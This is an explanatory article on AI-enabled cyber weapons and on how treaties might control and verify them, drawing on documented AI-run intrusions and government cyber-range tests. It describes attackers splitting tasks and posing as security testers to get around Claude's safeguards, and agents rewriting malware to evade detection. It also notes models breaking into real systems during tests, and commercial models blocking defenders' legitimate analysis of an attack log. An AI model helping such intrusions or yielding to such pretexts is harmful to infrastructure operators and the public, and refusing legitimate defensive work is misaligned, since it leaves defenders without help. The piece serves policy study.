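# International agreements on AI-enabled cyber weapons and how they could be verified

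## What is an AI-enabled cyber weapon, and what would controlling one mean?

An AI-enabled cyber weapon is an AI system, together with its tools and computing power, that someone uses or keeps ready to damage or disrupt computer systems. Stuxnet, an earlier cyber weapon that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010. People found the flaws it exploited, wrote its code and planned how to get it into the plant. As of December 2026, AI systems can do much of that work, which raises the question of whether governments could agree to limit them as they have limited nuclear and chemical arms.

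States have no agreed definition of a cyber weapon. An AI system that can break into a power company's network to sabotage it can also break in to spy, or to show the company where its defences are weak, a service that companies buy from security firms. Such AI is therefore dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, and whether it is a weapon depends largely on what its holder intends to do with it. The best-documented AI-run intrusions so far are cases of spying and theft, but they are still good evidence about weapons because spies and saboteurs take nearly the same steps until the final stage of an intrusion.

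### How an attack proceeds

An attack usually starts with a flaw, a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. If the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw, it is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. The attacker then writes an exploit, which is code or a sequence of steps that uses the flaw. The attacker gets into one machine with the exploit, or just with a stolen password. That machine is rarely the one the attacker wants, so the attacker collects passwords and access keys from it and uses them to reach other machines, which is called lateral movement. The last step is the effect, such as copying files, locking them for ransom or shutting down whatever the computers control.

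A case from September 2025 shows how much of a cyberattack an AI agent can carry out. An agent is a model connected to a program that lets it repeatedly run commands, read the results and choose what to do next. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. In one example, Claude scanned the target, found a flaw that let an attacker send requests through a server, wrote an exploit for it and confirmed that the exploit worked. After a human approved the break-in, Claude entered the network and began listing the systems inside. Claude's work took one to four hours, including the steps after approval, while the human's part took two to ten minutes.

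Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work over the whole campaign. Humans chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take. They also had to check Claude's output, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secrets it had discovered.

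By July 2026, the human share of the work was harder to see. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes an intrusion into the company's own systems that AI agents ran from end to end. A malicious dataset made one of the company's servers run the intruder's code when the server processed it. The agents then gained control of the underlying machine, collected credentials and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend. The log of their actions contained more than 17,000 events.

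Such cases are not typical of how criminals and spies use AI. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched what each had asked for against a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Together the accounts used AI for all 14 of the catalogue's broad tactics, from scouting to damage. But 69 percent used it to build tools such as malware, and only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it to move between machines inside a network (lateral movement). The sample includes only users of one company's models who left enough detail to classify, so the percentages are a rough guide. But they suggest that until early 2026 most attackers used AI to prepare and then did the work inside the network themselves.

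That may be changing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, found that AI directly executed or coordinated most of the cyber operations it describes, though Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable. A Russian espionage group had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware and rewrite it until none did. Humans still set the targets and reviewed the output.

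The last step, the effect, has the least evidence. In the same set of cases, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed, without demonstrating it, that they could control the current in customers' home car chargers. The other evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that testers let a model attack. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a range that imitates an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The evidence for the earlier steps is stronger. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off broke into a well-secured simulated network without human help in every completed run.

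### Five things an agreement could try to control

An AI-enabled cyber weapon consists of at least five parts, which may be in different countries and belong to different people, whereas a missile is a single object that an inspector can count.

The central component is the model weights, the numbers that make up an AI model. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text and code through it and adjusting the weights as they go. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without paying for the training. Most leading companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can watch for misuse and ban users. They also train their models to refuse harmful requests. Neither protection works once someone else has the file, because they can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without the company seeing what it does. Developers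 of open-weight models publish the file for anyone to download, so anyone can do this from the start.

Open-weight models also help defenders. When Hugging Face was responding to a cyber attack, its staff first asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack log, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. A rule against models that will handle attack code would also have stopped the staff from doing this.

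The model is surrounded by ordinary software, which engineers call scaffolding. It splits a large job into small ones, passes them to copies of the model, connects those copies to hacking tools and keeps track of progress. In the 2025 campaign, the scaffolding did much to defeat Claude's safeguards by handing out tasks that each looked innocent alone, while the operators posed as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests. The hacking tools were mostly free and standard. Guru and colleagues gave the group behind the campaign the highest possible risk score, 100, although it used 30 catalogued techniques, about the same number as dozens of medium-risk users. In their view, the group differed from those users in how its scaffolding chained the techniques together. Comparable frameworks are now free to download. Anthropic names one, PentAGI, and says such packages automate each step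 of an attack for anyone who installs them.

Compute is the processing a model needs, which engineers count in elementary arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute in one place. Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less per request, though the total adds up when thousands of agents work for days. Compute is the one ingredient that depends on scarce physical objects. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) points out that a chip can do only a known number of operations per second and that people can count, track and inspect chips, whereas code and models are very easy to copy. But an attacker doesn't need to own any chips. The Chinese group used Anthropic's compute through ordinary accounts, and one of the criminal groups in the 2026 cases ran its attacks for about three weeks using an access key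 stolen from a victim.

Exploits produced by an AI-enabled cyber weapon can remain usable after the weapon is gone. The US National Security Agency once held an exploit for Microsoft Windows called EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in 2017, and within months North Korean hackers had used it in the WannaCry attack and Russian hackers had used it in NotPetya, without needing the agency's experts. Similarly, a government that had a powerful model for a month could keep a store of exploits after losing the model, and an agreement that covered only model weights would not restrict those exploits. However, an exploit stops working on a machine once the software's maker fixes the flaw and the user installs the fix.

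The last part is the operation itself, the decision to attack a particular target at a particular time. Rules about conduct, such as a promise not to attack hospitals, apply here, whether a team of people or a team of AI agents carries out the attack. The operation is also the only part that a victim sees. When Hugging Face published its account, it knew in detail what the attackers had done but did not know which model had been used.

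### What arms control does

In arms control, states agree to restrict their own weapons. Brundage and colleagues treat it as regulation under unusually hard conditions, because no higher authority can punish a state that cheats. Agreements hold mostly through reciprocity, since a state that breaks one can expect its rivals to do the same.

International agreements control weapons in different ways. Some limit possession, like the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids its members to make or keep chemical weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol limited only use, so a country could sign it and go on stockpiling poison gas. Others limit transfer, like the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids states with nuclear weapons to pass them to anyone else. Others mainly provide transparency, so that each side knows roughly what the other has and does not arm against a threat that doesn't exist.

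In arms control, a declaration is a state's own statement of what it has. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member to declare, within 30 days of joining, any chemical weapons it holds. An inspection is a visit to check whether a declaration is true. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year each at the other's nuclear bases.

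Monitoring is broader than inspection and includes any collection of information about what a party is doing. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Verification and implementation* gives as examples the cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps running inside nuclear facilities and the testing of air, water or soil for traces of forbidden work. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that the American and Russian START treaties also provided for exchanging telemetry, the data that a missile sends back during a test flight.

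The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes monitoring, which is gathering data, from verification, which is the judgement political leaders make about whether a party is complying. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but monitoring may not lead to a judgement that both sides accept. In 2014 the United States concluded from its monitoring that Russia had tested a cruise missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it, and the two governments argued until the treaty collapsed in 2019, a dispute that more data might not have settled.

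A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of one side misreading the other, without limiting any weapon. For example, since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement that doesn't limit the number of test launches but requires each to notify the other at least 24 hours before test-launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack.

Brundage and colleagues conclude from past agreements that arms control works best when the line between allowed and forbidden weapons is clear, the weapon's horror outweighs its military value, states can check on each other, and few states need to join. In 2020, before anyone had an AI agent that could run an intrusion, they thought a broad ban on military AI was unlikely to succeed because the technology has so many uses, but that bans on particular applications might. Their advice to aim narrowly still looks right,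 and it makes the choice of what to control matter more, because the line between allowed and forbidden would fall in a different place for each of the five parts.

An agreement could use several kinds of control. Testers can set a model to attack practice targets and record how far it gets. OpenAI already has an internal threshold for such capabilities, called "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Governments could monitor chips by counting them and checking what they run. They could require secure storage for model weights and for exploits that still work, or export licences for models and chips. Notification rules could have them warn other governments about incidents or tell software makers about flaws. Governments could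 also ban attacks on certain targets, such as hospitals or the systems that control nuclear weapons.

| Object of control | Measures that could reach it | What could slip past |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Testing, secure storage, export licensing | Copies already published or stolen |
| Software tools around the model | Testing the model with its tools attached, export licensing | Free frameworks already in circulation |
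| Compute | Chip monitoring, export licensing | Rented or stolen access, small-scale use |
| Exploits | Secure storage, notification of the software's maker | Another finder of the same flaw |
| The operation | A ban on certain targets, notification between governments | An attacker nobody can identify |

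## Could AI-run cyberattacks kill large numbers of people?

No known cyberattack has killed people in large numbers. Researchers attribute a few dozen deaths in total to cyberattacks on hospitals, and hackers have blacked out parts of Ukraine at least three times with no known deaths. As of December 2026, though, AI can break into company networks cheaply and without human help. The case for an international agreement therefore depends a good deal on what an attacker would need beyond a break-in to cause mass casualties.

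### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

OpenAI rates the dangers of its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, whose April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, uses a much lower threshold. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage.

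SB 53's definition also covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. In the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, humans approved the main stages, so an attack run the same way might fall outside the definition however many people it killed. The law also excludes harm from lawful activities of the US federal government. These limits make some sense in a law about what AI companies must do, but a treaty would mostly concern governments, which would normally have people directing their attacks. OpenAI's definition of harm has no condition about human oversight, which makes it the better starting point for a treaty.

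### What AI can do inside a network

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the best result of any AI model at attacking a simulated company network. The network was weakly defended, and the 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it got through 22 steps on average. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but was not sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

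AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate account systems for the corporate, management and research sides, so a password stolen on one side shouldn't work on another. Administrators have a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software on the computers looks for malicious activity. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, unlike earlier ranges, had no weak path planted for models to find.

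Each model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no account there. Its goal was to take control of the research side, which it had to prove by recovering a scrambled form of the chief administrator's password. AISI gave it no other guidance. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

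GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed all its runs.

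Several conditions made the models' task easier. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off. In ordinary use, these safeguards would hinder an attacker, though not always. In OpenAI's tests of tricks for getting forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. No staff watched the network or responded to alarms. AISI also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly on simulated machines, and the computers lacked the security updates issued from September 2026 onwards.

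The most important condition is probably a mistake in the range's router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected services without first taking over the company's outward-facing machines, a step real attackers usually can't skip. The test is therefore strong evidence about what these models can do once inside a network, but weaker evidence about whether they can get in from outside.

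The lack of defenders also matters, because a model that experiments for 15 hours may well set off alarms. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, the model had a success rate of only 52 percent on tasks that involve evading detection. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. However, most real networks contain old, half-forgotten machines that Zero Energy lacked, and AISI thinks better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" cyber rating when it launched the model in November 2026, and Constantin reports that AISI considers the rating justified for both Astra models.

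Evidence from real attacks points the same way, but the known aims were spying and theft, and none of the cases below involved an attempt to hurt anyone. Claude did most of the hands-on work in the 2025 campaign. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services to the US government, mentions reports that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Models have also got into real companies' systems by accident during safety tests.

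### How a break-in could lead to deaths

A power company usually has an office network, for email and billing, and a control network that operates its equipment. Attackers typically get into the office network first, steal the passwords of staff who work on both, and use them to enter the control network. From there they can open circuit breakers, the switches that cut current to a town or district.

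Most deaths from a cyberattack on the power grid would come later and indirectly. Home ventilators and oxygen machines stop when their batteries run out. In winter, people get dangerously cold, or run generators indoors and die from the fumes. Hospitals have their own generators, but these need fuel deliveries after a few days, and the pumps at filling stations need electricity.

An attacker could change how much chlorine or other chemicals a water plant adds, but the water takes hours to reach homes, and plants have alarms and staff who test it. Loss of pressure seems the more likely danger, because hospitals, sewers and firefighters depend on running water. In the best-known suspected poisoning attempt, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced in 2021 that an intruder had raised the level of lye in the town's water more than a hundredfold before an operator reversed the change. The FBI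 later could not confirm that anyone had broken in, and the former city manager came to think that an employee had made a mistake.

The most direct way for a cyberattack to kill people is by disrupting hospitals. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, can cut staff off from patient records, laboratory results and scans. Staff go back to using paper, and ambulances take patients to other hospitals. These delays can be fatal for a patient who has had a stroke or is bleeding.

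### What cyberattacks have done so far

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The hackers had got into the companies' networks months earlier through infected email attachments. On the day, they used the companies' own remote controls to open breakers at dozens of substations, then damaged the devices that control rooms used to communicate with those substations. Crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. A second attack, in December 2016, blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The security firm Mandiant reported in 2023 that a third attack had caused an outage in October 2022, during a wave of Russian missile strikes.

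NotPetya, the Russian attack of June 2017, spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and wiped computers around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, which is ten times SB 53's $1 billion threshold but well below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, which took about ten days. Hospitals in Pennsylvania also lost systems, but nobody has confirmed that anyone died as a result.

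Researchers have measured deaths from cyberattacks only in hospitals. In *Hacked to Death?* (2023), McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay matched a list of ransomware attacks on US hospitals with the records of Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers people over 65. Normally about 3 in 100 Medicare patients in hospital die there, but about 4 in 100 died among those already in hospital when an attack began. They estimated from this that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The true toll is probably higher, since the estimate leaves out younger patients and people whose ambulance had to go further.

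Other evidence is mixed. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) studied the 2017 WannaCry attack on English hospitals and found fewer admissions but no increase in deaths. It is hard to prove that an attack caused an individual death. In 2020, German prosecutors examined the death of a woman whose ambulance had to avoid a hacked hospital in Düsseldorf, and decided that she would probably have died anyway. But in 2025, a London hospital trust confirmed that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing provider the year before had contributed to a patient's death by causing a long wait for a test result.

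The recorded toll is very far from mass casualties. The best estimate of casualties from six years of attacks on American hospitals, across dozens of separate incidents, is about equal to SB 53's threshold for a single incident. OpenAI's threshold is at least a few dozen times higher than SB 53's.

### What would have to be different

Accidental blackouts suggest how large an attack on a power grid would have to be to kill many people. In August 2003 a fault cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated in *Lights Out* that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, where most people had power again within about a day. That is roughly 11 deaths per million in a city of about 8 million. At that rate, a one-day blackout would have to affect about 90 million people to kill a thousand.

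*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and researchers at Cambridge University, describes a hypothetical attack of almost that size. In the scenario, malware damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without power, some for weeks. The report estimates the cost to the economy at between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion, and presents the scenario as extreme rather than likely. Such an attack would cross OpenAI's financial threshold even if it killed far fewer than thousands of people.

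How long the power stays off probably matters as much as how many people lose it. In February 2021 a winter storm left more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses without electricity, many of them for days. The state counted 246 deaths, most from the cold, though some of those people would have died even with the power on. An attacker who only opens breakers can't keep a region dark for long, because crews can close them again. Destroying equipment could cause a much longer outage, because a large transformer can take two years or more to replace and few utilities keep many spares.

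Equipment has protection against this kind of damage, so an attacker would have to disable that too, and at least two groups have tried. The 2016 attack on Kyiv included code to disable the relays that cut the current before it can damage machinery, according to a later analysis by the security firm Dragos. That part of the attack didn't work. In 2017 hackers put malware into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which are there to prevent explosions and leaks of toxic gas. The hackers made an error, the controllers shut the plant down, and the shutdown led investigators to the malware. If the malware had worked, the plant could have gone on running without its last protection against an accident. This is the closest hackers are known to have come to killing many people at one site.

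Attacks would also be deadlier if they happened simultaneously. When ransomware hit a hospital group in San Diego in 2021, two nearby emergency departments took the overflow. Dameff and colleagues (2023) found that stroke alerts at those departments rose by about three quarters during the attack. If the two departments had lost their systems as well, patients would have had to travel much further.

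AI could make the most difference by letting attackers target many systems at once. Until now, an attack on a control system has needed a skilled team working on a few targets for months. If costs are similar to those in AISI's test, a government or criminal group with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra could run hundreds of copies against hundreds of utilities for less than one specialist's yearly pay. Most of these attacks would probably fail, but an attacker who wants widespread disruption may not care much which ones succeed.

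### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics point out that an attacker who breaks into a utility's network still has to know which breakers to open and how to stop the staff from closing them again, and this differs from one site to another. The teams behind the failed attacks in Kyiv and Saudi Arabia had state support, plenty of time and specially written code, but they still made mistakes. Such mistakes are hard to avoid without a copy of the equipment to practise on, which an AI agent wouldn't have either.

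AI has made some progress at attacking industrial control systems. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview failed AISI's simulation of one because it got stuck in the office part of the network. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that a later version completed the simulation in some of its attempts and was the first model to do so. One simulated plant is weak evidence about real ones. But an attacker can sometimes stop essential services without any engineering knowledge. In May 2021 criminals locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US east coast. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and it stayed shut for five days.

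It is also unclear how well the models can find new flaws. Booz Allen tested nine leading models on a real flaw in a large, widely used software library that none of them had seen, and all nine scored zero, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Nearly all the models did well on flaws that testers had planted. The result shows a real limit of the models in that test, but attackers often don't need new flaws. When models got into real systems during tests in mid-2026, they used basic methods in most cases, such as using exposed passwords.

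The sceptics' best-supported argument is that victims recover quickly. Ukraine's crews restored power within hours in 2015, Maersk rebuilt its network in ten days, and hospitals hit by ransomware usually return to normal patient numbers within a few weeks. But those victims could get help from organisations that were still working. The number of specialists who can clean a control system after an attack is limited, and if a hundred utilities needed them in the same week, most would have to wait. Cheap AI attackers could also strike again during the repairs.

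The risk also depends on who would want to kill large numbers of people. Criminals mostly want money, and a mass killing would bring them military-scale retaliation. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. States carry out most attacks on infrastructure. The NCSC chief puts their share in the UK at 75 percent, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. A state can expect retaliation for killing civilians, which is a strong reason for restraint in peacetime but a much weaker one in war. Deterrence also has little effect on a small group that wants to kill and doesn't expect to survive. Such groups have lacked the skill to attack a power grid, and AI could give them some of it.

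### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The same model that finds a flaw for an attacker can find it for the software's maker, who can then fix it for everyone. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it started a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that sceptics also point to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and was released without causing a catastrophe. The sceptics had more support in September 2026. Software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, while nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

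David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, nevertheless thinks AI favours attackers for now. An attacking agent can tell at once whether it has succeeded, because the exploit either works or doesn't, and it can try again if it fails. A defending agent has no such clear signal, and it works on live systems, where installing a bad fix or blocking the wrong traffic can cause the outage it was supposed to prevent. A person therefore has to approve its actions, which takes time. The NCSC is building an AI defence system called Cyber Shield for government networks and infrastructure, but Chismon says this kind of defence can't be relied on yet.

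In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it attributed to free hacking frameworks combined with cheap open-weight models and illegally resold access to other models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using only familiar weaknesses, that their tools were noisy enough to detect easily, and that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The agency warns that later tools may be quieter.

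That reassurance is weakest for infrastructure, where control equipment often runs for decades and some of it no longer gets security updates. Even when an update exists, an operator may have to wait months for a planned shutdown to install it. A flaw that a software company fixes in a day can therefore stay open in a power station for a year, and attackers can study the published fix to find it. The NCSC expects attackers to use AI at scale against known flaws in old infrastructure technology by 2028. It also thinks an AI-powered ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure is highly likely by then, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). Past attacks suggest that a single such attack would more likely cause disruption and perhaps a few deaths than mass casualties.

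## Which international rules already apply to cyber operations?

No international rule forbids a country from building or keeping an AI-enabled cyber weapon. Binding international law covers cyber operations, meaning what states do to other countries' computers, but hardly regulates the models, compute and exploits behind them. All UN members accept that international law applies to cyber operations, but they disagree about how. More than 100 states have published their views, alone or through bodies such as the African Union, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a transcript of a July debate.

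### The UN Charter

The UN Charter of 1945 prohibits the threat or use of force against another state, and allows a state to defend itself against an armed attack. Most governments that have published a view judge a cyberattack by its effects, so destroying a chemical plant with malware would count as force just as bombing it would. They agree much less about attacks that break nothing, such as a blackout that lasts an hour. Stuxnet caused physical damage, but the experts whom NATO's cyber defence centre invited to write the *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of the law, disagreed about whether it amounted to an armed attack. James Lewis, who has written a history of the UN talks in RUSI's *UN Norms* (2026), thinks states will not agree on a definition of force in cyberspace, because the major powers want to keep that decision political.

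Two other rules apply to less serious operations. One forbids a state from coercing another in its internal affairs, such as elections. New Zealand told the July 2026 meeting that states accept this rule but have not agreed when a cyber operation becomes coercive. The other rule requires states to respect each other's sovereignty. France holds that merely entering its computer systems without permission may violate its sovereignty, while Britain has argued since 2018 that no such separate rule exists in cyberspace. If a state's AI agent got into a power company's control network and waited there, the state might therefore have broken international law in France's view but not in Britain's. International law also does not generally forbid spying.

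The UN Charter applies to an attack whatever tool the attacker uses, so it still binds a state that attacks with an AI agent. But it doesn't restrict owning such an agent. Its only means of checking compliance is the UN Security Council's general power to investigate disputes, and the United States, Russia and China can each veto the Council's decisions.

### The law of armed conflict

Once a war has begun, the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies too. Its principle of distinction allows attacks only on military targets. A power station that supplies both an army base and a city can be a military target, but the principle of proportionality forbids attacking it if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Many lawyers think this harm includes indirect harm that the attackers can foresee, such as the deaths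 of people whose home ventilators lose power.

An autonomous agent makes that judgement harder, because its commanders may not know which networks it will pass through or what it will disable on the way. Attackers can lose control even of ordinary malware, as happened with NotPetya, which did most of its damage far from Ukraine.

States disagree about which cyber operations count as attacks. Israel counts an operation as an attack only if it could be expected to cause physical damage, while France includes operations that only disable a system. Israel also holds that only tangible things count as objects under this law, which would leave much civilian data outside the rules on attacking civilian objects. It told the July meeting that states should not assume rules made for the physical world apply unchanged in cyberspace.

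Hospitals have stronger protection. Warring parties must "respect and protect" them, and many governments read this as forbidding any serious interference with a hospital's work, even if the interference doesn't count as an attack. A hospital loses this protection only if someone uses it to harm the enemy and continues after a warning.

The 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. With narrow exceptions, its members may not attack them, even when they are military targets, if the attack could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. This rule covers only those three kinds of site, so a petrochemical plant like the Saudi one that hackers attacked in 2017 has only the general protection that civilian sites have. Russia and China have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel, Iran and India have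 not.

The same protocol contains the only rule in this body of law that could apply to an AI-enabled cyber weapon before anyone uses it. A member that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use. But each government conducts its own review and need not publish the result. Governments may also disagree on whether a general-purpose model is a weapon.

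Enforcement happens after a violation, if at all. The protocol set up a fact-finding commission, which can investigate only states that have accepted its authority. It did not open its first investigation until 2017, and Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019. The International Criminal Court can try individuals, but the United States, Russia and China are not members. In December 2025 the court's prosecutor published a policy on war crimes and other grave crimes committed by cyber means, which the Cybersecurity Tech Accord welcomed in *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026).

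### Treaties against cybercrime

The two binding treaties that deal specifically with computers are about crime. The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, has about 80 members, including the United States but not Russia or China. Members must make it a crime to break into computers, and must help each other collect evidence. They must also outlaw making or selling programs designed mainly for computer crime, with an exception for authorised security testing. That rule could apply to someone who sells an AI model retrained for hacking, but it would hardly apply to a general-purpose model. It does not apply to soldiers or spies acting with their government's lawful authority.

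The UN Convention against Cybercrime started as a Russian proposal, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. More than 70 states signed it in Vietnam in October 2025, according to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group. The group and human rights organisations fear that authoritarian governments will misuse the treaty's broad definitions of crimes. Negotiators plan to start work in January 2027 on a protocol that would add more offences.

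Neither treaty limits what an army or intelligence service may own, and neither provides for inspections. A committee of Budapest Convention members reviews whether each country has passed the laws it promised, but a country could satisfy that review while holding a large store of exploits.

### The eleven norms of 2015

In 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms for cyberspace. They are voluntary, so a state that ignores one has not broken the law unless the act was already illegal. In shortened form, states should:

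1. cooperate to make cyberspace more stable and secure;
2. consider all the relevant information before blaming anyone for an incident;
3. not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber acts;
4. help each other against criminal and terrorist uses of technology;
5. respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
6. not damage critical infrastructure;
7. protect their own critical infrastructure;
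8. respond when another state asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure;
9. keep supply chains secure and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools;
10. encourage people to report software flaws, and share remedies;
11. not attack other countries' computer emergency teams, or use their own for attacks.

The sixth norm matters most for preventing mass casualties, but its full wording is weaker than the short version. It covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so disagreements about what that law requires also affect the norm. It also covers only intentional damage or disruption, which leaves out malware planted in a power grid for a future war that has not yet damaged anything. Lewis suggests closing this gap with a new norm under which states would not plant such malware in peacetime.

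The first of the Ukrainian blackouts happened on 23 December 2015, the same day the General Assembly called on all states to follow the experts' report containing the norm.

The ninth norm comes closest to a rule on AI-enabled cyber weapons. A government could cite it to justify stopping a company from publishing the weights of a model that is very good at hacking. But the experts wrote it with malware and hidden functions in mind, and a model that also writes ordinary software is not obviously a malicious tool. Lewis notes that the norms do not address AI and recommends updating them.

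The norms have no agreed means of verification either. The chair of the later UN talks drew up a voluntary checklist of practical steps, but Lewis considers its demands minimal, such as acknowledging receipt of a message. In *A UN Effect?*, a study of how the European Union applies the norms, Pawlak (2026) argues that their effect depends mostly on what governments do at home to carry them out.

### Did the US–China promise of 2015 work?

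In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise that neither the US nor the Chinese government would carry out or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. Spying for national security remained acceptable. The leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, endorsed the same principle two months later.

In June 2016 the security firm FireEye reported that it was seeing far fewer successful intrusions by groups based in China. The promise can't explain the whole decline and may explain little of it, because FireEye's figures showed that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Other possible causes are the United States charging five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption in them.

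According to Lewis, the agreement collapsed after a few months, when Chinese state and private hackers resumed stealing commercial secrets and the United States did not object. Other evidence suggests it failed more slowly. A senior official at the US National Security Agency said in November 2018 that China was violating the agreement, though the number of intrusions had fallen dramatically since 2015. The following month, the United States charged two more Chinese hackers over a campaign against technology companies that had continued into 2018.

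Lewis thinks the main problem was that the two sides understood the national security exception differently. China considered it legitimate to steal purely commercial technology if that strengthened the country's technological base, and the United States did not. China was also unable or unwilling to control private hackers. An agreement on AI-enabled cyber weapons could run into both problems, because rivals would have to agree on which purposes are forbidden and answer for groups they may not fully control.

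The promise did not mention AI, though its wording would cover the theft of a company's model weights for commercial gain. Each government had to rely on its own intelligence and on reports from hacked companies to judge whether the other was keeping its word.

### From temporary talks to a permanent UN forum

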